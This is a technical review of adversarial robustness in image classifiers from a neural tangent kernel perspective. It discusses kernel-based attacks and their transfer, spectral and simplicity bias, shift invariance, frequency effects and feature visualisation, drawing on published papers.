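The second direction is a useful non-robust feature. It predicts the label better than guessing, and a model that doesn't use it leaves a fifth of the target's variance unexplained. But a step of 0.1, only a tenth of the typical size of x₁, is twice the typical size of x₂ and enough to reverse the sign of x₂ on about 95% of inputs.

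The best direction for an attacker also changes during training. When the model has fitted 95% of the first direction, its weight on x₂ is only 0.06, so an attacker with a fixed step length should push mainly along x₁. The weight on x₂ matches the weight on x₁ after about 14 times as much training, when the model has fitted only a tenth of the second direction. The idea behind this example comes from earlier work. Tsilivis and Kempe credit Gabriel Goh with showing in 2019 how useful non-robust features arise in a simple linear model.

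### When a small eigenvalue is harmless

A small eigenvalue isn't enough to make a feature exploitable, because the labels also have to contain the pattern. Suppose the target in the example were 0.8·z₁ + 0.004·z₂. The eigenvalues would be the same and the second direction would still take 400 times as long to learn, but its final weight would be 0.08. A step of 0.1 along it would move the output by 0.008, a tenth as much as the same step along the first direction.

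The gradient of the kernel matters too. For training inputs spread evenly around a circle, the features are waves, and a wave of frequency 10 is ten times as steep as a wave of frequency 1 with the same height. At the crest of a wave, the slope is zero whatever the eigenvalue, so a small step from there barely changes the feature. An attacker gains most from the feature at inputs where the wave crosses zero.

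In higher dimensions, the eigenvalue becomes a poor guide to steepness. On the unit sphere in 10 dimensions, doubling the degree of a high-degree spherical harmonic makes its eigenvalue about a thousand times smaller, but its average slope only about doubles if its size is held fixed. Under the linear model's rule, the slope would increase by a factor of about 32, the square root of a thousand.

The attack also changes the class only if the combined fall is larger than y·f(x), so a steep feature may do little damage if other features give the correct class a large lead. The decomposition therefore shows where sensitivity can come from, but it doesn't prove that features with small eigenvalues are the fragile ones. Tsilivis and Kempe had to attack the features one at a time to find out how each feature's robustness relates to its eigenvalue.

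### Do attacks on the kernel fool real networks?

The formula describes an infinitely wide network, so Tsilivis and Kempe checked whether the attacks it gives also work on finite ones. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 ReLU units to classify all ten MNIST digits or to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. They trained only the first layer and left the output weights at their initial random values of +1 or −1. Training took 100,000 steps, each using the whole training set, with a learning rate of 0.01. They repeated each setting with three random seeds.

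The kernel of this architecture has a short formula:

Θ(x, x′) = (½ − θ/2π) · x·x′

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. A ReLU unit is active on an input if its weighted sum is positive, and only active units pass a gradient to their weights. The bracket is the fraction of random units that are active on both inputs. It is one half for inputs pointing in the same direction and zero for opposite ones.

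They compared the network with the kernel in two ways at matching times in training. First, they computed the cosine similarity between the network's loss gradient and the kernel's, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Second, they measured the network's accuracy under FGSM computed from its own weights and under the attack computed from the kernel alone. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

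The gradients agreed closely throughout training. On MNIST, the plotted similarities were between 0.70 and 1, whereas two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. On CIFAR-10, the kernel's attack lowered accuracy about as much as the network's own attack at each stage, and both eventually reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

The CIFAR-10 result is more informative for comparing the two attacks. On MNIST, the robust accuracies were at most 2%, so even a crude imitation of the network's gradient might have looked just as effective. Tsilivis and Kempe also made the kernel easier to match to the network by subtracting the network's initial output. They aligned the two training times by hand at epoch 1,000, then assumed that the times were proportional.

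Networks with different seeds had nearly the same loss gradients, all close to the kernel's. This suggests why adversarial examples transfer between independently trained networks in the kernel regime. The networks have the same architecture and training data, so they approximate the same function and are vulnerable to the same input changes. Tsilivis and Kempe speculate that the kernel might also explain transfer between networks of different depth, because the kernel formula for a deep fully connected network builds on the formula for a shallower one.

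### An attack without the weights

Attacks that use the gradient normally require the trained weights. An attacker without them can query the network many times, or train a substitute and hope that examples that fool the substitute also fool the network. The kernel attack requires neither queries nor a substitute, because the closed-form prediction depends only on the architecture, how the weights are initialised, the training data and the training time. An attacker who knows these can compute the attack before anyone has trained the network.

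The training data may be harder to get than query access, and the computation is heavy because it involves the Gram matrix of the whole training set and the derivative of the kernel between the attacked picture and every training picture. If an architecture has no convenient kernel formula, Tsilivis and Kempe suggest averaging the empirical kernels of several freshly initialised networks and computing the derivatives automatically.

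The experiment did not include deep or convolutional networks, large learning rates or training on small random batches. Its CIFAR-10 task had two classes instead of ten, and its attacks took a single step. Tsilivis and Kempe argue that similar gradients should let the kernel reproduce any gradient-based attack, but attacks with many steps also depend on the gradient at points away from the original image. They acknowledge that the claim needs a thorough study across architectures, kernels and datasets.

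The same formula can also guide changes to the training pictures. The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack uses it to make changes too small to notice, which cause networks trained on the altered pictures to perform badly on clean ones. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) found that adversarial training and simple image transformations weaken the attack, and that several later methods outperform it.

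### Why ReLU kernels react strongly to tiny steps

The eigenvalues and labels determine the size of the learned function, but how far a function of a given size can move also depends on the kernel. Any kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, Θ(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). For the NTK, Φ(x) is the infinite-width version of the network's parameter gradient at x. If a function f has norm ‖f‖, then

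|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖

Bietti and Mairal prove that Φ is not Lipschitz for a two-layer ReLU network, which means that the distance between two feature vectors can exceed any fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. As a result, a function can be arbitrarily steep even if its norm is only 1.

The cause is the gradient of the first layer. When a hidden unit switches on or off as x moves, its contribution to Φ(x) jumps. Turning x by a small angle θ switches a fraction θ/π of the random units. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the squared distance between the feature vectors, so the squared distance grows in proportion to θ and the distance in proportion to √θ.

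In Bietti and Mairal's normalisation, turning a unit-length input by an angle of 0.01 moves Φ by about 0.08. A turn 100 times smaller moves it by about 0.008, only 10 times less. The ratio of feature distance to input distance therefore grows as the step shrinks, here from about 8 to about 80. Bietti and Mairal also prove an upper bound with the same square-root behaviour, so small steps still have limited effects, but this bound is much looser than a Lipschitz bound.

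If only the output layer trains, the rough part disappears and the feature vectors move no further than the inputs. Smooth activation functions also avoid the problem. For softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, the feature distance on the unit sphere is at most about 1.75 times the input distance. Tsilivis and Kempe trained the first layer of ReLU networks and froze the output layer, so their kernel contains only the rough part.

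*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) disputes Bietti and Mairal's proof. It argues that the kernel Θ(x, x′), viewed as a function of x with x′ fixed, is Lipschitz near x′, and reports that this also holds in practice. The two claims seem compatible, because one is about the kernel and the other is about its feature vectors. At a small angle θ from x′ on the unit sphere, the kernel has fallen by about θ/π, which is a moderate slope, while the distance between the feature vectors is about √(2θ/π), which rises very steeply near θ = 0.

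A trained kernel predictor is a weighted sum of such functions, one for each training picture, so its slope is finite. The slope can still be very large if the weights are large, as when two nearly identical pictures have opposite labels. Bietti and Mairal's theorem therefore shows only that a small norm doesn't by itself limit the slope, not that the function a network learns is steep.

They also suggest that finite networks may have another source of adversarial instability, because a network of finite width lies outside the space of functions that the smoothness results cover. The transfer experiment shows little sign of this at widths of 1,000 and 10,000, where the kernel's attack already accounts for nearly all of the damage.

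### What shift invariance does to the margin

Changing a network's architecture can change the best direction of attack, even with the same training pictures. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this for networks whose answer stays the same when the picture shifts horizontally or vertically, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite one. Convolutional networks often have this property at least approximately, and it usually improves accuracy.

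The example has two training pictures of d pixels. Both are grey, with every pixel equal to 0, except for a dot one pixel in size at the same position, which is white (1) in one picture and black (−1) in the other. The distance between the pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences, is 2. A linear classifier can place its boundary halfway between them, and an attacker then has to move a picture by a distance of 1, which erases the dot and leaves plain grey.

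A shift-invariant linear classifier has to give the same answer wherever the dot is, so it can only add up all the pixels with equal weights. If the picture has d pixels, an attacker can bring the sum for the white-dot picture to zero by lowering every pixel by 1/d, which moves the picture a total distance of 1/√d. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, this distance is 1/28, and each pixel changes by about 0.0013. Shift invariance has shrunk the margin, the width of the gap between the classes, from 2 to 2/√d.

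Singla and colleagues prove that infinitely wide networks behave the same way on this pair. The minimum-norm interpolant for the fully connected two-layer NTK has a flat boundary perpendicular to the dot picture. For a two-layer convolutional kernel that averages over all positions, the boundary is perpendicular to a uniform change in brightness. Finite networks trained on the two pictures also needed perturbations of about 1 when fully connected and about 1/√d when convolutional.

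The evidence on real data is less direct. Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with fully shift-invariant ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Both kinds had similar accuracy on clean images, but the fully connected networks were more robust to PGD, especially when larger changes were allowed. In a better-controlled test, they varied only the padding around the MNIST digits. Depending on the padding, between 18% and 98% of a network's predictions stayed the same after a random shift. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust.

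They report the same tendency among larger networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNets, a family of deep convolutional networks, gave the same answer after an image was shifted more than 75% of the time, compared with 35% for AlexNet, an older convolutional network. AlexNet was less accurate on unaltered images but lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. The networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of shift invariance.

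Shift invariance doesn't always make a network less robust. In a synthetic test, Singla and colleagues gave each class 50 random perpendicular vectors. The average adversarial perturbation, which is larger for a more robust network, was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a convolutional one. When they built one class from sine and cosine waves with odd frequencies and the other from waves with even frequencies, the convolutional network was more robust, at 0.272 against 0.129. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine already in its class, so requiring the same output for every shift adds no new directions. With random vectors, the shifted copies spread into the whole space and can come much closer to the other class.

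## Are the features learned first the robust ones?

In the kernel regime, a network learns the features with the largest eigenvalues first. To test whether these features are also the hardest to attack, Tsilivis and Kempe measured how accurately each of the 100 NTK features with the largest eigenvalues, used alone, classifies held-out images before and after an FGSM attack on that feature. The attack budgets were 0.3 for the ten MNIST digits and 8/255 for cars against aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.

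They repeated this for fully connected kernels of five depths and convolutional kernels of two depths. Each Gram matrix covered 10,000 training images, according to Tsilivis and Kempe's supplement, though the main text gives 50,000 for MNIST. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust on both datasets, and the plots differed little between architectures. Many other features, which look like noise to people, did better than chance on clean images but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack.

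Tsilivis and Kempe infer that standard training first fits useful robust features and later gains accuracy by adding useful non-robust ones. This would explain why a network can lose robustness while its clean accuracy is still rising. They associate the robust features with the functions that spectral bias favours, which vary slowly across the space of images.

The evidence is a set of scatter plots, and the claim is no more precise than "tended". The plots cover 100 of the 10,000 features, and a one-step attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. The threshold for calling a feature robust is also low, especially on MNIST. With ten classes, an NTK feature multiplies a fixed list of ten scores by one number that depends on the picture. The feature predicts the digit with the highest score in the list when that number is positive, and the digit with the lowest score when it is negative.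 Each feature can therefore predict only two of the ten digits, which limits its accuracy to about 20%. To count as "robust", an MNIST feature only has to keep some part of that 20% under attack.

### A geometric reason

A feature's robustness depends on how fast it changes relative to its typical size, so the factor 1/λ_i in the formula for an NTK feature doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Multiplying a feature by a positive constant leaves its sign unchanged, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of a one-feature classifier, with or without an attack.

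Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, had already given a reason to expect slowly changing features at one end of a spectrum. Their method uses neither a neural network nor labels. They link two pictures whenever the distance between them is at most some threshold T, then look for a way to assign a number v_i to each picture that makes

Σ (v_i − v_j)², summed over all linked pairs,

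as small as possible. Giving every picture the same number would make the sum zero but would tell the pictures apart in no way, so they require the numbers to average zero and their squares to add up to 1. The best assignment is then an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which pictures are linked and how many links each one has. It is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue.

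Suppose the pictures form two clusters. Pictures in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, pictures in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and the threshold for a link is 6ε. The feature takes one value on the first cluster and another on the second. An attacker who moves every picture by up to ε can change any distance by at most 2ε. This can't break a link within a cluster or create one between clusters, so the feature stays exactly the same.

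For general data, Garg and colleagues prove that, up to a flip of sign, an attack changes the whole vector of feature values by at most

2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) )

λ₂ and λ₃ are the second- and third-smallest eigenvalues, and the plus and minus signs refer to graphs with thresholds T + 2ε and T − 2ε. The feature is robust if the second eigenvalue barely depends on the threshold and lies well below the third. They also prove a partial converse, that if a dataset has any robust feature, their method finds one that is robust to attacks a sixth as large. The guarantee weakens as the number of links per picture grows and is informative only for extremely large datasets, so they regard it as mainly theoretical.

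The normalised Laplacian is the identity matrix minus a rescaled matrix of similarities, so its smallest eigenvalues correspond to the largest eigenvalues of that rescaled matrix. In one version of the method, the similarity of two pictures is exp(−0.1‖x − x′‖²), a Gaussian kernel. The robust features are then the leading eigenvectors of a rescaled Gram matrix, though the kernel is not the NTK.

On MNIST, Garg and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 20 such eigenvectors. For large enough perturbations, it was more accurate than a small adversarially trained network. However, they designed the attacked images to fool the network and then reused them on the spectral classifier, because computing gradients through the eigenvectors took too much computation. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might do more damage. In another test, they adversarially trained a network on each of the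 45 pairs of digits. After they removed one outlier, their bound had a correlation of 0.52 with the networks' error under attack.

### A proof for NTK features, and what it leaves open

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, set out to prove what Tsilivis and Kempe had observed. If an attacker changes x by δ, a Taylor expansion gives

f^(i)(x + δ) − f^(i)(x) = λ_i⁻¹ · (δ · ∇_x Θ(x, X) + remainder) · v_i v_iᵀ Y

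They assume that the kernel's gradient with respect to x is Lipschitz, meaning the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance x moves. This limits the remainder. They treat everything except 1/λ_i as bounded by a constant, so feature i can change by at most order 1/λ_i.

This is only an upper bound. It limits how far a feature with a large eigenvalue can move, but a feature with a small eigenvalue may also move very little. The bound does not account for how the product of ∇_x Θ(x, X) and v_i usually shrinks along with λ_i. With the linear kernel, for example, a feature whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller is only 10 times as steep, while the bound allows it to be 100 times as steep.

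The smoothness assumption is also a problem for ReLU networks. As x moves away from a training picture in any direction, the similarity falls in proportion to the angle between them, so the kernel's gradient jumps at that picture. The numerical check by Singh and colleagues does not test this case, because it uses a linear network. It has 100 inputs and 1,000 random training samples, with a variance of about 1.32 in one input and 1 in the others.

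A companion result shows that gradient descent also learns the directions of largest variance first in any model of the form β·φ(x), where φ is a fixed set of features and training adjusts only the weights β. But Singh and colleagues add that these directions are robust only if they align with the true signal. Gradient descent can learn a direction early because the data vary a lot along it, even if it carries no information about the label.

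### A defence built on the leading directions

The same paper turns the idea into a defence for networks that someone has already trained. The procedure treats the activations in the last layer before the output as φ(x) and computes their covariance matrix over the training set, with eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors u_i. For each class c, with output weights β_c, it gives every eigenvector the score

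λ_i (β_c · u_i)²

The method keeps the K best eigenvectors for each class and projects the output weights onto the space they span. Singh and colleagues usually set K to the number of classes. The network stays the same size, and the time to classify an image hardly changes.

The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Singh and colleagues computed the attacks against the defended network itself. IAT and TRADES are variants of adversarial training.

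| Training | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% → 88.5% | 1.0% → 4.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.5% → 83.2% | 42.2% → 43.3% |
| IAT | 91.9% → 91.3% | 44.8% → 47.0% |
| TRADES | 81.2% → 80.7% | 51.9% → 53.5% |

The gains are consistent but small, and removing the weaker directions leaves an ordinary network far from robust. Singh and colleagues also tried attacks that average over random image transformations, under which the PGD-trained network improved from 36.0% to 37.9%. The defended version of that network scored 46.0% against attacks transferred from the undefended version and 43.3% under direct attack. The direct attack was more effective, which is some evidence that the defence doesn't work merely by giving the attacker useless gradients.

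They also report a gain under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. For one large network, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.7%. But under FAB, one of the attacks in the suite, they report almost no change (60.18% before the defence, 60.21% after). A picture counts as correct under AutoAttack only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so the defended network's 60.7% for the whole suite should not be higher than its 60.21% for FAB alone.

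The defence's results are also weaker evidence about eigenvalues than they might seem. In the bound from which Singh and colleagues derive the score, the term for the attack is the same whichever directions the network keeps, so the best directions are the most informative ones, as they prove. In the earlier example with two inputs, x₂ had a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the target were 0.4·z₁ + 0.8·z₂, the final weights would be 0.4 and 16, and the scores would be 0.16 for the first direction and 0.64 for the second. The defence would rank the second direction higher, although a step of 0.1 along it moves the output by 1.6, compared with 0.04 along the first.

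The projection's effect also depends on the layer where it is applied. When Singh and colleagues moved it one layer earlier in the PGD-trained network, robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 36.1%, so the leading directions of a layer's activations are not necessarily the robust ones.

### Why robust features don't add up to a robust classifier

If the NTK separates robust features from non-robust ones, discarding the non-robust ones might produce a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe tried this by ranking the features by their accuracy under attack on validation images, then adding them together one by one, starting with the most robust, up to about 30. They attacked each resulting classifier with FGSM and ten-step PGD, and also tested it on adversarial examples made with the full kernel.

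On cars against aeroplanes, this gave some robustness, which peaked at a certain number of features and fell when more were added. On MNIST, no selection of features gave more than trivial accuracy without losing robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of standard models are probably not sufficient on their own, and that some form of data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary, at least for the models they tried.

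Part of the reason is that robustness doesn't carry over from single features to their sum. Suppose two features output 1.0 and −0.8 on a picture with label +1, and one small change to the picture can lower both by 0.3. The first feature alone would still classify the picture correctly, with an output of 0.7, but the sum would fall from 0.2 to −0.4 and give the wrong label. Features that disagree leave the classifier with a small margin, and an attacker can change all of them at once.

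Having ten classes makes this worse. A single feature can separate two classes, such as cars and aeroplanes, but an MNIST classifier has to combine several features to separate ten digits, and its answer depends on the differences between ten scores. However, the MNIST attack budget of 0.3 is also nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure comes from the number of classes.

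The result fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that training on "robustified" pictures gave almost no robustness when the pictures were made using an ordinary network. In both cases, it seems that one can't simply extract a robust classifier from what an ordinary model has learned.

### When the first feature is the weak point

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue nearly the opposite in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They say networks can be fragile because they rely on the simplest feature and never learn the others.

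"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data with that feature alone. In the paper's main synthetic dataset, each input has 50 coordinates, and any one of them is enough to predict the label perfectly. On the first coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

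To see which coordinates a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced some of them with values from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the network to chance performance. Scrambling all 49 complex coordinates didn't affect how well it separated the classes and hardly changed its output scores. The same happened with 249 complex coordinates. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

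They found the same behaviour with images that stack an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs the digit zero with cars, and the other pairs the digit one with trucks. Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50, used only the digit, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

A classifier that uses one coordinate has a smaller margin than one that averages over all d coordinates. A change of order 1 is enough to fool it, however large d is, whereas fooling the averaging classifier means changing a large share of the coordinates, which takes a total distance of order √d. Shah and colleagues computed single perturbations that each fool a network on many inputs. For the stacked images, 99.3% of such a perturbation fell on the digit. Adversarial training helped only partly, and the networks still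 ignored the complex coordinates.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when it is worse than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy and the complex features with 100%, but fully connected networks used the simple feature alone and reached about 95% on test data. Shah and colleagues also prove for a simplified dataset that a network with one hidden layer relies on the linear coordinate, even if the gap between the classes is much smaller along it than along the more complex coordinate. In that case, the network learns the less robust feature first.

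The theorem uses nearly the same architecture as Tsilivis and Kempe's transfer experiment, with a trained ReLU layer and frozen output weights. But the initial weights are very small, and those on the linear coordinate grow far beyond their starting size, so the network is not in the kernel regime. The data are also artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such studies use semi-synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature, and they propose a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

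According to Tsilivis and Kempe, the features a network learns late make it easier to fool, whereas Shah and colleagues hold that learning more of them would make it harder to fool. Both can be right about their own data. In Shah's datasets, the complex coordinates vary over roughly the same range as the simple one, so an attacker has to change the input a lot to override them all. In the linear example with x₁ and x₂, the late feature depends on an input that hardly varies, so a tiny change overrides it. Photographs probably contain features of both kinds.

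### Evidence from image frequencies

Even if networks learn smooth functions first and adversarial perturbations consist of fine detail, it doesn't follow that early features are robust. Smoothness here refers to frequency in function space, or how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes, while fine detail refers to spatial frequency within an image. The evidence on the spatial frequency of adversarial perturbations is also mixed.

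In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added wave patterns of fixed total size to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time, and measured each network's error rate. An ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Adversarial training made the network much more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the lowest ones. When the images instead contained random noise restricted to a narrow band of very low frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits a separate 2019 study by Tsuzuku and Sato with finding the same pattern.

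The perturbations that fool a network also depend on how it was trained. Yin and colleagues found that they are relatively high in frequency for an ordinary network and more concentrated at low frequencies for an adversarially trained one. A defence that only removed fine detail would therefore leave a network open to other attacks.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, report that clean and attacked pictures differ mainly at low frequencies. This seems to contradict Yin's result for ordinary networks, but the two papers may define high-frequency differently. Yin and colleagues call a perturbation high-frequency by comparison with natural pictures, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. A perturbation with 60% of its energy at low frequencies would still count as high-frequency compared with a photograph with 95%.

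Fine detail is also useful for classification. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with only the high frequencies left. The networks reached about 50% accuracy, even though the pictures look almost blank to people. With only very low frequencies, which left blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%. High and low frequencies both contain patterns that predict the label, and a network can be fragile to changes in either.

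### The answer depends on the norm

The budget's norm can reverse the ranking of two features. Consider a linear feature w·x whose weights w have total length 1, so that their squares add up to 1. If the budget limits the total distance (the ℓ2 norm) to ε, an attacker can move the feature by exactly ε, whatever its weights. If it limits the change to each pixel, the attacker can move the feature by

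ε · Σ_k |w_k|

This is ε for a feature that reads a single pixel value and ε√d for one that spreads its weights evenly over all d pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.

We can compare two such features in a linear model. The first measures the brightness of the whole picture and has a standard deviation of 5, which means the average brightness typically varies by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the value of one pixel and has a standard deviation of 0.25.

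| | Whole picture | One pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time (whole picture = 1) | 1 | 400 |
| Shift under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 0.1 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations |
| Shift under a per-pixel budget of 8/255 | 0.35 standard deviations | 0.13 standard deviations |

The feature the model learns first has an eigenvalue 400 times larger than the other's. It is 20 times harder to disturb with the ℓ2 budget but nearly three times easier with the per-pixel budget. For linear features, a larger eigenvalue guarantees more robustness relative to the feature's size only in the ℓ2 norm. Under a per-pixel budget, a direction spread over all d pixels needs up to d times the variance of a single-pixel direction to be equally robust.

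The margin argument of Shah and colleagues also uses the ℓ2 norm. If each feature is its own input coordinate and the attack is instead limited in how much it can change each coordinate, an attacker can shift all d coordinates at once by the full amount allowed, and averaging over them loses its √d advantage. However, their experiments randomly rotate the data, which spreads each feature over all the coordinates and restores the advantage.

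Tsilivis and Kempe limited how much each pixel could change, which puts broad features at a disadvantage, so their choice of norm can't explain why the leading features tended to be robust. The theory behind Singh and colleagues' defence applies to the ℓ2 norm. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 guarantee would have to hold up to a distance of 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5 in their main ℓ2 experiments.

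## Do the dominant kernel features match what people see in an image?

Two papers from 2022 show the leading NTK features and describe them very differently. Tsilivis and Kempe found the top features of infinitely wide networks interpretable. On a CIFAR-10 picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth to capture horizontal edges. The first five features looked fairly similar across seven kernels. However, many useful features with smaller eigenvalues looked random.

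Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, studied the empirical NTK of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Before training, the kernel's top four eigenvectors looked like pure noise. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, they seemed to show object edges but were still largely uninterpretable. After 100 epochs of adversarial training, they clearly resembled different classes.

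The two papers conflict only over the untrained kernel, because Tsilivis and Kempe did not draw the features of a trained network's kernel.

### Two ways to draw a feature

An eigenvector has one entry per training picture, so it needs some conversion before anyone can look at it. Tsilivis and Kempe used the input gradient:

1. Choose an NTK feature f^(i) and a picture x.
2. Compute ∇_x f^(i)(x), which has one number per pixel value.
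3. Display those numbers as an image.

The result shows which change to that particular picture would raise the feature fastest.

Loo and colleagues instead searched for an image that matches the eigenvector:

1. Take 500 training pictures and one of the network's ten outputs, the score for "dog".
2. Compute the Gram matrix for that output and its eigenvectors v_i.
3. Convert each eigenvector into a direction in parameter space, p_i = Σ_j v_ij ∇_w f(x_j).
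4. Adjust an image x until its own parameter gradient, ∇_w f(x), has the highest possible cosine similarity with p_i. Then repeat the search for the lowest.

The third step adds up the outputs with weights v_ij and differentiates the total once, which avoids storing a gradient with more than a million entries for every picture. The fourth step gives two images per eigenvector because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. Loo and colleagues report that the other nine outputs gave very similar eigenvectors.

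### Why the pictures can disagree

Both methods draw the same underlying function. The inner product of p_i and ∇_w f(x) is Σ_j v_ij Θ(x, x_j), which is the NTK feature up to a constant. For a given kernel and labels,

f^(i)(x) = (v_iᵀ Y / √λ_i) · √Θ(x, x) · cos(p_i, ∇_w f(x))

Tsilivis and Kempe plot the gradient of this function at a photograph, while Loo and colleagues look for the image at which the cosine is largest or smallest. In a linear model, f(x) = w·x, both methods give the same picture, because the gradient is proportional to p_i everywhere and the image best aligned with p_i is p_i itself.

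The gradient method's picture can differ from the image that maximizes the feature when the feature is nonlinear. Suppose the feature of an image x is (a·x)(b·x), where a and b are perpendicular patterns of norm 1, such as horizontal and vertical stripes. If x contains only horizontal stripes, the gradient is proportional to b, so the gradient method draws vertical stripes. But among images of the same norm, an equal mix of both patterns gives the highest value.

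The search can also move outside the set of natural photographs, because the cosine does not measure how realistic an image is. A feature could respond sensibly to photographs and still reach its highest value on a noisy pattern that no camera would produce.

The gradient method is more likely to give something that looks like a photograph. A fully connected kernel depends on x only through its length and its inner products with the training pictures, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the training pictures and x. With a nearly linear kernel, the weights from a leading eigenvector add up what many pictures have in common. The weights from a late eigenvector mostly cancel this and leave fine detail, which could explain why later features look random.

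The two papers also used different networks and data. Tsilivis and Kempe used kernels of fairly shallow networks, averaged over infinitely many random units, and 10,000 images from two classes. Loo and colleagues used the kernel of a single randomly initialized deep, finite network and 500 images from ten classes. Some of the noise in their initial eigenvectors may come from using only one initialization. Neither paper applies both visualization methods to the same kernel, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the visualization method.

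Neither paper measured interpretability with human subjects. Tsilivis and Kempe marked their checklist's questions about human subjects as not applicable, and Loo and colleagues described the images in their own words. "Interpretable" here means that the researchers could name what they saw in a handful of pictures. Other viewers might not name the same things without an explanation.

### Why colour and brightness come before object parts

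There is little reason to expect the leading features of an untrained kernel to match objects, because the architecture and the training pictures determine the initial Gram matrix without the labels. In a two-class problem, the labels enter an NTK feature only through v_iᵀ Y, which scales the feature or flips its sign. Shuffling the labels of the cars and aeroplanes would therefore change the contrast and sign of Tsilivis and Kempe's gradient pictures but not their patterns, unless v_iᵀ Y happened to be exactly zero. A "dominant colour" feature reflects how the photographs vary, not how they are labelled.

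Since large eigenvalues go with patterns that vary a lot across the training pictures, object parts are at a disadvantage because they are small. Suppose that each of a picture's 3,072 pixel values has a standard deviation of 0.25 and that any two have a correlation of 0.1. With a linear kernel, the variance along the direction of overall brightness is

0.25² · (1 + 3,071 · 0.1) ≈ 19

If a headlight covers 30 pixel values and those values are perfectly correlated, the variance along the headlight's direction is only 0.25² · 30 ≈ 1.9. Overall brightness has ten times the variance, even though the pixel values it combines are only weakly correlated. Headlights also appear in different places in different pictures, which spreads their variance over many directions.

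A broad pattern can still help with classification. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) note that birds and ships in CIFAR-10 both tend to have blue backgrounds. A network could use the blue to separate birds from frogs without detecting a wing or a beak.

### What a network uses early in training

Refinetti and colleagues proposed that networks first classify pictures by simple statistics of each class. The simplest is the mean, the class's average picture. The next simplest is the covariance, which describes how pairs of pixel values vary together. Higher-order statistics describe relations among three or more pixel values and carry much of the information about sharp edges and shapes.

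Refinetti and colleagues worked out the order mathematically for a single neuron. Its weights first turn towards the difference between the two class means, then adjust for the covariance, and finally for higher-order statistics. The neuron's decision boundary is a straight line throughout, so the order in which a network uses statistics differs from spectral bias, which is about how complicated the learned function is. They say the two ideas are related but neither directly implies the other.

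To test deeper networks, they trained a ResNet-18 on each of three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set and compared its accuracy on real test pictures with that of a ResNet-18 trained on the real data. Two of the imitations were their own, and Nakkiran and colleagues had made the third with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Training data | Steps for which accuracy matched |
|---|---|
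| Random pictures with the right mean and covariance for each class | about 50 |
| Pictures from a generative adversarial network for each class | about 1,000 |
| More realistic pictures from a diffusion model | about 2,000 |

The pictures in the top row are blurs of colour, yet for 50 steps training on them worked as well as training on real photographs. The general pattern also appeared in a two-layer network, a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

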